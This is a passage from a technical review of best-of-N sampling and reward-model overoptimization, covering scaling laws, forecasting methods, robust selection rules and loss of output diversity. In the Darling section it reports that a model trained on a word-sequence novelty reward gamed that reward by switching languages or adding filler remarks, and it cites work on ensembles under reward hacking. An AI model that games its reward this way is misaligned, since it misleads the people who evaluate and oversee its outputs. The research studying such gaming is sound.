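| 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 100 | 27% |

Sampling about two answers works best here, and best-of-16 is worse than picking at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this kind of competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It finds that with normally distributed scores, accuracy can fall as more answers are sampled if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough.

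Gui and colleagues also consider the case where the error is independent of quality and quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that a top score almost always requires high quality too, so the chosen answer's quality keeps rising with $N$. With Laplace errors, which have thicker tails, it levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, an occasional enormous error produces the top score regardless of the answer's quality, so the chosen answer is no better than a random one if $N$ is large enough.

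Selection can also lower true reward from the start, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows in a small exact calculation where the proxy overrates an output that is already common. With another proxy, which makes large errors on rare, poor outputs, average true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then drops towards 0.10 as $N$ grows.

Reward models fail this way less often than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks from Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 32 answers per prompt and correctness as the reference label. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole pool. Eurus-RM-7B did best at $N = 2$ and lost 5.9 percentage points by $N = 32$. For three other reward models, any selection made the results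 worse.

Accuracy in mathematics also falls with larger pools and weaker reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer the school mathematics problems in GSM8K up to 512 times each. Accuracy with the OASST reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$.

Reward scores can't be used to detect a fall in answer quality, because the highest score keeps rising with $N$ even when quality falls. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that uses only scores, but it works only when correct and incorrect answers form separate score clusters. In Gui and colleagues' data, a score-only measure of spread was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on $N$ would help. The average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of answers and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted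 this almost perfectly, but they require labels.

### KL divergence and the laws fitted to it

Researchers often plot these curves against KL divergence instead of $N$. KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers away from the model's original one. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. An answer that outscores a share $u$ of the model's answers becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely, if there are no ties. For the selected answer, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

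$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.19 nats for $N = 2$, 0.64 for 4, 1.84 for 16, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Tied scores reduce the divergence. If five sixths of a model's answers share the top score, the divergence can't exceed $\log(6/5)$, or 0.18 nats, no matter how many answers we sample.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. They couldn't afford enough human labels, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average "true" reward from best-of-N followed

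$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The first term resembles the normal model, because $m_N$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The second term represents the damage from overoptimization. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. A peak at $d = 2$, for example, would correspond to about 150 answers.

They chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they held up better. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

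KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same reward as best-of-N at a much higher KL divergence, so a safe KL limit for one method isn't safe for the other.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

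where $K$ is now the limit on KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The argument has two halves. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no selection rule with a divergence of $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the data can't support more than the gain from picking the best of those, which grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further selection has no more information to use.

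The returns on data are therefore small. If the law held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only 40%. To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on datasets in this size range and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gains fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. But $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies.

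The "true" reward in these experiments came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, not from people. The proxies learned from its labels, so the curves measure how well small models imitate a large one. If the large model overrates long answers, a proxy that does the same counts as accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that a 70B Nemotron reward model, perhaps an earlier version of this one, had a correlation of only 0.08 with human ratings of open-ended answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. With human ratings, the peak could come at fewer samples than either law suggests.

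Creative writing has the same gap in the evidence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used AI judges to train models to write stories, then rated the results with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with a judge that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak rating. One model trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. The study tested training rather than best-of-N, and the two kinds of judge were themselves trained differently. It still shows that a judge's accuracy on existing answers may not predict what happens under heavy selection.

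### Forecasting the gain from repeated human ratings

PACE is a method for forecasting the gain in human ratings before anyone optimises against a proxy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start from a set of items that several people have each rated. They consider a gentle form of selection that multiplies each item's probability by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its proxy score and $t$ sets the strength. For small changes, the gain in average human rating is approximately

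$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence itself, not its square root. If $J$ is the human rating minus its average and $Z$ is the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, the coefficients are

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

$A$ is the correlation between scores and ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings, times $\sqrt{2}$. $B$ adjusts for the shape of the relation between scores and ratings. Its first part is negative if items with extreme scores, high or low, tend to have below-average ratings. Its second part corrects for skew in the scores. In the normal model, $B$ is zero.

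For the six metaphors, $A$ is 0.78 and $B$ is −0.51. At $d = 0.10$, the first term alone predicts a gain of 0.25 rating points, and both terms together predict 0.20. The exact gain is 0.19. $B$ is negative because of A6, which has an extreme score and a very low rating, so further selection gains less once A6 has become rare.

Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients on 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. The table shows the results at $d = 0.10$. Each dataset has its own rating scale, so figures are comparable only within a row.

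| Items and proxy | Actual mean gain | Average error, $A$ only | Average error, $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The errors with both coefficients are 4% to 17% of the actual gain, which is good for such a simple method. For stories, $B$ adds little. In three of the four rows, the proxy is one human rater and the reference label is the average of the others. The GPT-4o row is therefore the most relevant to AI judges, and it has the largest relative error. The main tests also reweight all the items together, not the answers to each prompt separately, so some of the gain could come from favouring prompts that get good answers, which doesn't help best-of-N.

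The bigger obstacle is that Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to $d = 0.10$, and best-of-2 already has a divergence of 0.19 when there are no ties. To stay within that range, you would have to use best-of-2 for about three quarters of requests and return a single random answer for the rest. Of the 2,101 best-of-N results they examined, only four fell inside the range, and all four involved proxies that gave most items the same top score. A negative $B$ doesn't predict a later fall either. PACE can help researchers decide whether a proxy deserves further testing, but it can't help them choose between best-of-4 and best-of-16.

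### Whether best-of-N is a good rule at all

Some theoretical work suggests that best-of-N is the wrong way to use an imperfect score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues (2025) proved this for the average true reward, assuming that the reward model's squared error is small on typical answers. This assumption allows large errors on rare answers, which best-of-N tends to select. The alternative from Huang and colleagues penalises moving far from the language model's usual answers.

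Sriraman and Block reply that average reward is often the wrong target because people usually give comparisons, not scores. They instead study the win rate, or how often people would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model. The proxy's error $\varepsilon$ is the share of random answer pairs it ranks wrongly, and a pair counts as half an error if it is tied under the proxy or under human preference but not both. They prove that, measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is as good in the worst case as any selection rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

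The proof uses the fact that best-of-N makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely. A mistake that affects a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary comparisons can therefore affect a share of at most about $N\varepsilon$ after selection. Increasing $N$ makes the sample more likely to include the best answers, but too large an $N$ multiplies the mistakes.

The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other average quality. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so average quality matters more when a rare failure would do serious harm. Sriraman and Block's guarantee also requires a very accurate proxy. At 70% pairwise accuracy, $N\varepsilon$ is already 1.2 for best-of-4, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because a win rate can't exceed 1. Best-of-4 may still work well with such a proxy, but the theorem doesn't show it. Sriraman and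 Block say that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated method in Huang and colleagues' own experiments.

Both sides agree that too large an $N$ makes results worse. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from a fixed share of top-scoring answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. For example, a developer using the top tenth would return one of the ten best answers from 100 samples, or one of the 100 best from 1,000. Sampling more answers then makes the cutoff more precise without making selection stricter. The developer still has to choose the share, which is as difficult as choosing $N$.

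### Making selection less sensitive to errors

Soft best-of-N draws one of the $N$ answers at random, with probabilities that rise with the score:

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

A small $\lambda$ comes close to ordinary best-of-N, and a large one comes close to a random pick. With $\lambda = 1$, the expected rating of the metaphor chosen from the six is 3.75, slightly below the 3.80 from always taking A1. The muddled answer has a 2% chance of being chosen, and the thief metaphor's chance rises from zero to 11%. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) finds that this softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

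A simple limit on $N$ may work as well as soft best-of-N. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide whether each combination of task and reward model needed a limit, and the other half to test it. In the six combinations with a bad top eighth, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A rank-based version of soft best-of-N produced the same gain to within 0.1 points.

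Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. If the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the penalty is proportional to the prediction error. The table gives the best accuracy at any $N$, then the accuracy at $N = 512$.

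| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helps, but on the two harder benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score worked best. The reward model was apparently so weak there that using it did more harm than good. Typical answers are a safe choice in mathematics if the model usually reasons correctly. For metaphors, the same penalty would probably favour the river metaphor over the thief, because it lowers the scores of unusual answers.

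Averaging several scorers is another common remedy, and it works only as far as their errors differ. If each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma_e^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $c$, the average score has an error variance of

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,c\right)$$

With $c = 0.5$, five judges are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects this formula to selection. If the judges' average error has variance $v$ and no unusually heavy tails, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most about $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, not counting any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In this example, going from one judge to five would lower that limit by 23%.

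Disagreement among the judges is a poor warning sign because they can all make the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal such an error. If five judges all overrate rivers by half a point, their scores look exactly as they would if rivers really were half a point better. Only an outside check, such as human ratings, can distinguish the two cases. A stronger AI judge can't fully replace human ratings, because its own mistakes would look like errors shared by the whole panel.

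### Choosing N from few ratings

The subset method needs a reference label for every answer in the pool, which would take 96,000 human ratings for 240 prompts with 16 answers each and 25 raters per answer. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BoN-DR, a method that needs a label for only one answer per prompt. The labelled answer must be an ordinary sample from the model, such as one a user has already seen and rated.

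The researcher then samples more answers to the same prompt and scores them without collecting more human ratings. These scores are used to estimate the share $u$ of the model's answers that score lower than the rated one. Best-of-N would return the rated answer $N u^{N-1}$ times as often as a single sample would. Multiplying each human rating by this weight and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of best-of-N's average rating. At $N = 4$, an answer at the 90th percentile of scores gets a weight of 2.9 and one at the median gets 0.5.

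Large weights make the estimate noisy, so BoN-DR adds a prediction $\hat\mu$ of each answer's rating, perhaps from an AI judge. For each prompt it computes

$$\hat v_N + w_N\,(y - \hat\mu)$$

where $\hat v_N$ is the average predicted rating of the best-of-N winner, estimated by the subset method, $w_N$ is the weight and $y$ is the human rating. Good predictions leave only small differences for the weights to magnify. Bad ones add noise but no bias, because the second term corrects them on average.

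Schweisthal and colleagues offer two ways to choose $N$. Value Maximization chooses the $N$ with the highest estimated value. Safe Improvement computes a lower confidence limit on the gain of each $N$ over a single answer and chooses the $N$ with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it chooses $N = 1$. The limits account for comparing several values of $N$ on the same data, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

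Tests of the method on GSM8K used three answering models and two reward models. The estimates followed the true accuracy closely, and at $N = 256$ the weights without predictions gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide. With a strong answering model and the weak OASST reward model, always using $N = 256$ often made accuracy worse than a single answer. The Safe Improvement and Value Maximization rules both did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices.

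Nobody has yet reported such a test with human ratings, but we can roughly estimate how precise it would be. Suppose we have one person's rating of one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, with the variances assumed earlier (0.25 between answers and 1.0 between raters). The normal model with a correlation of 0.27 predicts gains of 0.14 points at $N = 4$, 0.24 at $N = 16$ and 0.34 at $N = 100$. Using the weights alone, the standard errors of the estimated gains are about 0.04, 0.10 and 0.25. A thousand ratings could therefore confirm a gain at $N = 4$ and probably at $N = 16$, but a gain or loss at $N = 100$ would be hard to detect.

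## Selecting by score without losing variety

Best-of-N returns a single answer, but variety can only be measured across several. Whether selection appears to make a model's output more uniform therefore depends on which answers a researcher compares.

### Three places to look for a loss

The candidate pool may contain little variety because the model keeps writing the same thing. Even if the pool is varied, the selected answers may be alike, so everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same idea. Answers to different prompts may also become more alike, for example if the reward model gives higher scores to the same tone and layout for every prompt.

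Whether a study finds a loss of variety can depend on where it measures. Suppose selection always returns the most familiar answer to each of a hundred prompts. The hundred winners differ because the prompts do, so a measure across prompts shows plenty of variety. But someone who sends one of those prompts a hundred times gets the same answer every time.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested best-of-2 on watermarked text. A watermark slightly shifts a model's word choices so that software can recognise the text. They measured variety by the type-token ratio (the same as distinct-1) over all answers in a dataset.

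| Model | Watermark | Single answers | Best-of-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KGW | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −6% |
| Phi-3-mini | KGW | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −4% |

Word variety rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other. A change in answer length could explain differences this small, since longer texts get lower word-variety ratios. Verma and colleagues conclude that selection preserves variety across prompts. They add that selection reduces variety among the candidates for one prompt "by definition", but they didn't measure this. Selection necessarily reduces the number of answers, but whether the winners of repeated selections resemble one another depends on the scorer.

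They also argue that the variety users experience is variety across a dataset. That is true of one person who asks many different questions, but a teacher reading thirty essays on the same topic will notice if the selected essays are all alike.

### What happens to the metaphors

One pool is enough to estimate variety among the winners. The subset method for best-of-N curves gives each answer's chance of winning, and adding these chances within a meaning group $c$ gives the chance that the winner expresses that idea:

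$$P_N(c) = \sum_{j \in c} \binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}$$

As before, $K$ is the size of the pool and $j$ is an answer's rank, counting from the lowest score. The calculation needs scores and meaning groups but no human ratings. The pool has to be much larger than $N$, because the highest-scoring answer wins $N/K$ of the subsets. In a pool of fifty, it wins 10% of them at $N = 5$ and 32% at $N = 16$, so the winners look alike at large $N$ whatever the scorer prefers.

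The six metaphors are a very small pool, but they show the pattern:

| Selection | River | Weaver | Thief | Muddled | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 3.46 |
| Reward score, $N = 2$ | 80% | 13% | 7% | 0% | 1.87 |
| Reward score, $N = 3$ | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1.22 |
| Human ratings, $N = 2$ | 40% | 27% | 33% | 0% | 2.96 |
| Human ratings, $N = 3$ | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 2.80 |

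At $N = 3$, selecting by reward score almost always returns a river, while selecting by human ratings returns one less often than a single draw would. The difference comes from how the scores and ratings rank the good answers. A judge that scored all five good answers equally would only remove the muddled one, and the winner would be a river 60% of the time. The reward model raises this to 95% by scoring rivers above the other good answers.

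But even a perfect scorer doesn't preserve variety indefinitely. At $N = 6$, selecting by human ratings gives the thief every time, although a few people dislike it.

Even a mild preference for one kind of answer has more effect as $N$ grows. Suppose half of a model's answers are rivers and half are thieves, all equally good, and the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If rivers score 0.5 higher on average, the top-scoring answer is a river 57% of the time at $N = 2$, about 71% at $N = 16$ and about 78% at $N = 100$.

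The loss of variety can build up if developers train the next model on the selected outputs. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports simulations of this with simple statistical distributions instead of language models. When the selected samples replaced the old data in each round, the rarer component of a mixture disappeared completely with 100 or 300 samples, and almost completely with 500. Adding the selected samples to the old data weakened the effect but didn't prevent it.

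### Whether preference data favour familiar text

A reward model might prefer rivers because the people who supplied its training data did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text when the true quality is equal. They write the reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

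where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model (one without later training as an assistant) gives to the answer, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

The estimates of $\alpha$ come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, both many standard errors above zero.

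The effect is modest for a typical pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means 64% of people prefer an answer that is more predictable by one nat per token. The story pairs in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) differed by only 0.3 to 0.45 nats on average, and a gap of 0.4 gives 56%. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable ones may be clearer or more complete, in which case raters have good reason to find them more helpful.

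Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this bias is enough to make a trained model repeat itself. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal true quality, the best possible policy under the biased reward has probabilities

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

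This works like lowering the temperature, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 favours the most likely answers. When answers are equal in quality, the more familiar ones are favoured.

The measured bias may be too weak to produce a collapse this way. The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so for a 20-token metaphor one has to divide $\alpha$ by 20. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is then about 1.3 instead of 6.7. If the base model is three times as likely to write one sentence as another equally good one, a $\gamma$ of 1.3 raises that ratio to about 4 to 1, whereas 6.7 would raise it to about 1,600 to 1.

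*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces repetition to a different cause, the training that teaches models to follow instructions. On prompts that called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. For some of these prompts, the top option's raw score was more than 14 nats above the next, so even at a temperature of 2 it would be about 1,100 times as likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can also be more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

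Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each version wrote short stories for ten prompts, and a base model from the other family measured how predictable they were. For Zephyr, the average surprise per token fell by 24.9% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. After the next stage, training on preferences, it was 24.0% below the original level. OLMo-2's figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, the whole change came before preference training began. (A model's stories can be predictable and still differ from one another, so this is only indirect evidence about variety.)

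They also used each version to judge the other family's stories. When comparing two stories, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 3 points on an average pair. The study tested judges with 7 billion parameters, not human preferences, so it doesn't refute the HelpSteer result. But it suggests that training on preferences doesn't necessarily give a judge a strong preference for familiar text.

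Asking a judge to assess creativity directly may make the problem worse. Every trained judge in the study passed a basic check when asked which story was better but failed it when asked which was "more creative". On the creativity question, one judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

Some finished judges seem to favor familiar text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to predictable text no matter who wrote it. In its own analysis, judges shared a large preference for model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own output. If that finding holds, using another company's model as the judge won't remove the preference.

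### When the candidates are too much alike

Selection also achieves less when the pool has little variety. In the normal model, the gain from best-of-N is proportional to the standard deviation of quality within the pool, and near-duplicates differ little in quality. If the standard deviation in the earlier example were 0.25 rating points instead of 0.5, best-of-16 would gain 0.12 points, less than the 0.14 that best-of-4 gained before.

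Selecting by score helps only if the answers differ in quality, and answers with different ideas may be equally good. If people like five original metaphors equally, choosing one by score doesn't improve the result, although a user might still want to see all five.

Training on a single reward can remove useful differences between a model's answers. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, VPO, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt. In one test, a model had to plan a route through a maze, collecting gold and diamonds, avoiding lava and reaching the exit. No route could do all of this perfectly. The table shows the average reward of the best route among $k$ attempts.

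| Model | $k = 3$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.714 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| VPO | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

After GRPO, 30 attempts were no better than 3 because nearly all of them earned the same rewards. VPO kept improving up to about 10 attempts. The untrained model was worst at $k = 3$ but best at $k = 30$, though only in the maze. On reading-comprehension questions, it reached only 0.423 at $k = 30$, compared with 0.728 for GRPO and 0.832 for VPO.

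VPO has the model write a set $S$ of three answers in one output, so that each can depend on the ones before it. It keeps the parts of the reward separate, as a vector $r(x, y)$, and scores the whole set by

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y \in S}\; w \cdot r(x, y)\Big]$$

where the weights $w$ are random and add up to 1. If the weights favour gold, the route with the most gold counts, and if they favour safety, the route that avoids lava does. Three copies of one compromise route therefore score worse than three specialists.

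These results have limits for anyone who selects open-ended answers with a reward model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked the best attempt by the task's actual reward, so the table shows results for a perfect scorer. VPO also needs parts of the reward to conflict. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, the five quality scores came from one reward model and mostly rose and fell together, and VPO did the same as ordinary training or worse. VPO also loses some quality when the user wants only one answer, as on a programming benchmark where GRPO did better with a single attempt.

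A model can produce a varied pool with less compute if the prompt asks for several answers at once. Verbalized sampling, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper of the same name, asks for the answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. But the probabilities may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asking GPT-4o for a list of 100 answers covered 93% of the possible ones, and also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 87%. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92% to 94%. Answers in one list also depend on each other, so best-of-N formulas that assume independent draws no longer hold exactly.

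### Training for quality and variety together

Darling, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewards variety directly. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and a classifier sorts them into meaning groups. The classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, but it can read much longer texts. Each answer's reward is then

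$$r_{\text{Darling}} = r(x, y_i) \times d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the share of the other answers that differ in meaning from it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Each river metaphor differs from three of the five other answers, so its $d_i$ is 0.6. The weaver and thief metaphors and the muddled answer differ from all five, so their $d_i$ is 1. With human ratings as the measure of quality, the reward for A1, a river metaphor, falls from 3.8 to 2.28, while the thief metaphor's stays at 4.1. The muddled answer's reward stays at 2.1, almost as high as A1's, although its human rating is much lower.

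Multiplying quality by variety avoids having to put them on the same scale, but the result then depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every reward score makes no difference under the Bradley–Terry model, but after multiplication it would put the muddled answer at 9.2, above A1's 7.1.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 user prompts. "Distinct answers" is the NoveltyBench count out of ten. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o and corrected for length.

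| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| Quality × new word sequences, without rescaling | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone more than halved the number of distinct answers, and Darling avoided this loss. Darling's win rate is also 6.5 points higher than that of ordinary GRPO, the comparison the paper emphasises. But Darling omits a GRPO step that divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences. When the quality-only version omits this step too, Darling's lead falls to 2.6 points, and to less than one point on the creative-writing prompts of another benchmark. Darling's advantage in variety remains large, but it also depends on omitting the step, because Darling produced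 only 3.35 distinct answers with the step included.

The row with word sequences shows a version that replaces the classifier with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the others. On writing tasks, this version had almost the same win rate but produced fewer distinct ideas. In mathematics, the model learned to make its word sequences unique without giving a new solution, by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training and 26.9% for Darling.

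A classifier can reward superficial differences too. One test prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the whole thought process. The original 70B Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it named three different shops in four answers, but each answer came with a long explanation. Two answers recommended the same shop for different reasons, and Li, Zhang and colleagues describe them as meaningfully distinct, though a user who wanted one name might disagree.

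Another method, DQO, uses embeddings instead of meaning groups. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* defines its objective, apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log \det(L + I)$$

The matrix $L$ holds the similarities between the $k$ answers, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ now sets the weight given to variety. The determinant is large when the answers' embeddings point in many different directions. Adding $I$ keeps the logarithm from approaching minus infinity when two answers are nearly identical.

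Average distance can be higher for a repetitive set of answers than for a varied one, and the determinant guards against this. Suppose a model recommends cities, and two of them have a similarity of only 0.3. If two answers name the first city and two name the second, the average distance (1 minus similarity) is 0.47. If four answers name different cities, and every pair has a similarity of 0.6, the average is only 0.40. The determinant of $L + I$ is higher for the varied set (10.4) than for the repetitive one (8.6).

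In the paper's experiment with city recommendations, training on reward alone led the model to name the same city repeatedly. Adding average distance led it to concentrate on two cities, and using the determinant instead gave the widest spread. DQO still has the same problem with paraphrases as the embeddings it relies on.

With a finished model, a developer can preserve variety during selection instead. One rule is to discard clear failures, take the highest-scoring answer from each meaning group, and pick one of those at random. For the metaphors, this would return the river, the weaver and the thief equally often, with an average rating of 3.93, compared with 3.80 for best-of-6. This example makes the rule look better than it should because the reward model ranks the good answers almost backwards. With a better reward model, the rule would reduce quality somewhat compared with best-of-6.

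### What regularised best-of-N favours

A regulariser is an extra term that discourages extreme choices, and it can reduce variety. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, propose MBR-BoN, which selects

$$\arg\max_y \Big[ R(x, y) + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{y'} U(y, y') \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward score, $U$ is the cosine similarity between two answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to similarity. The extra term is an answer's average similarity to the whole pool, so it favours the most central answer. With a very large $\beta$, the reward score no longer matters.

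If similarities are 0.9 between metaphors with the same idea and 0.7 between others, each river has an average similarity of 0.82 (counting its similarity of 1 to itself) and every other answer has 0.75. Even if the scores matched the human ratings exactly, a $\beta$ above 4.5 would make A1 beat the thief. The method is meant to penalize the muddled answer, but it penalizes the thief equally. Like pessimistic scoring, the term doesn't separate overrated answers from good original ideas.

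Jinnai and colleagues tested the method with up to 128 answers per prompt and three weak reward models. In most settings, the chosen answers scored lower than ordinary best-of-N winners on the reward model used for selection, but higher on Eurus, a stronger reward model. This suggests that the extra term prevented some overoptimization. However, the researchers didn't collect human ratings, and they had used Eurus to choose $\beta$ on a separate set of prompts, which gave their method some advantage when Eurus scored the answers.

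### Selecting and grading with different scorers

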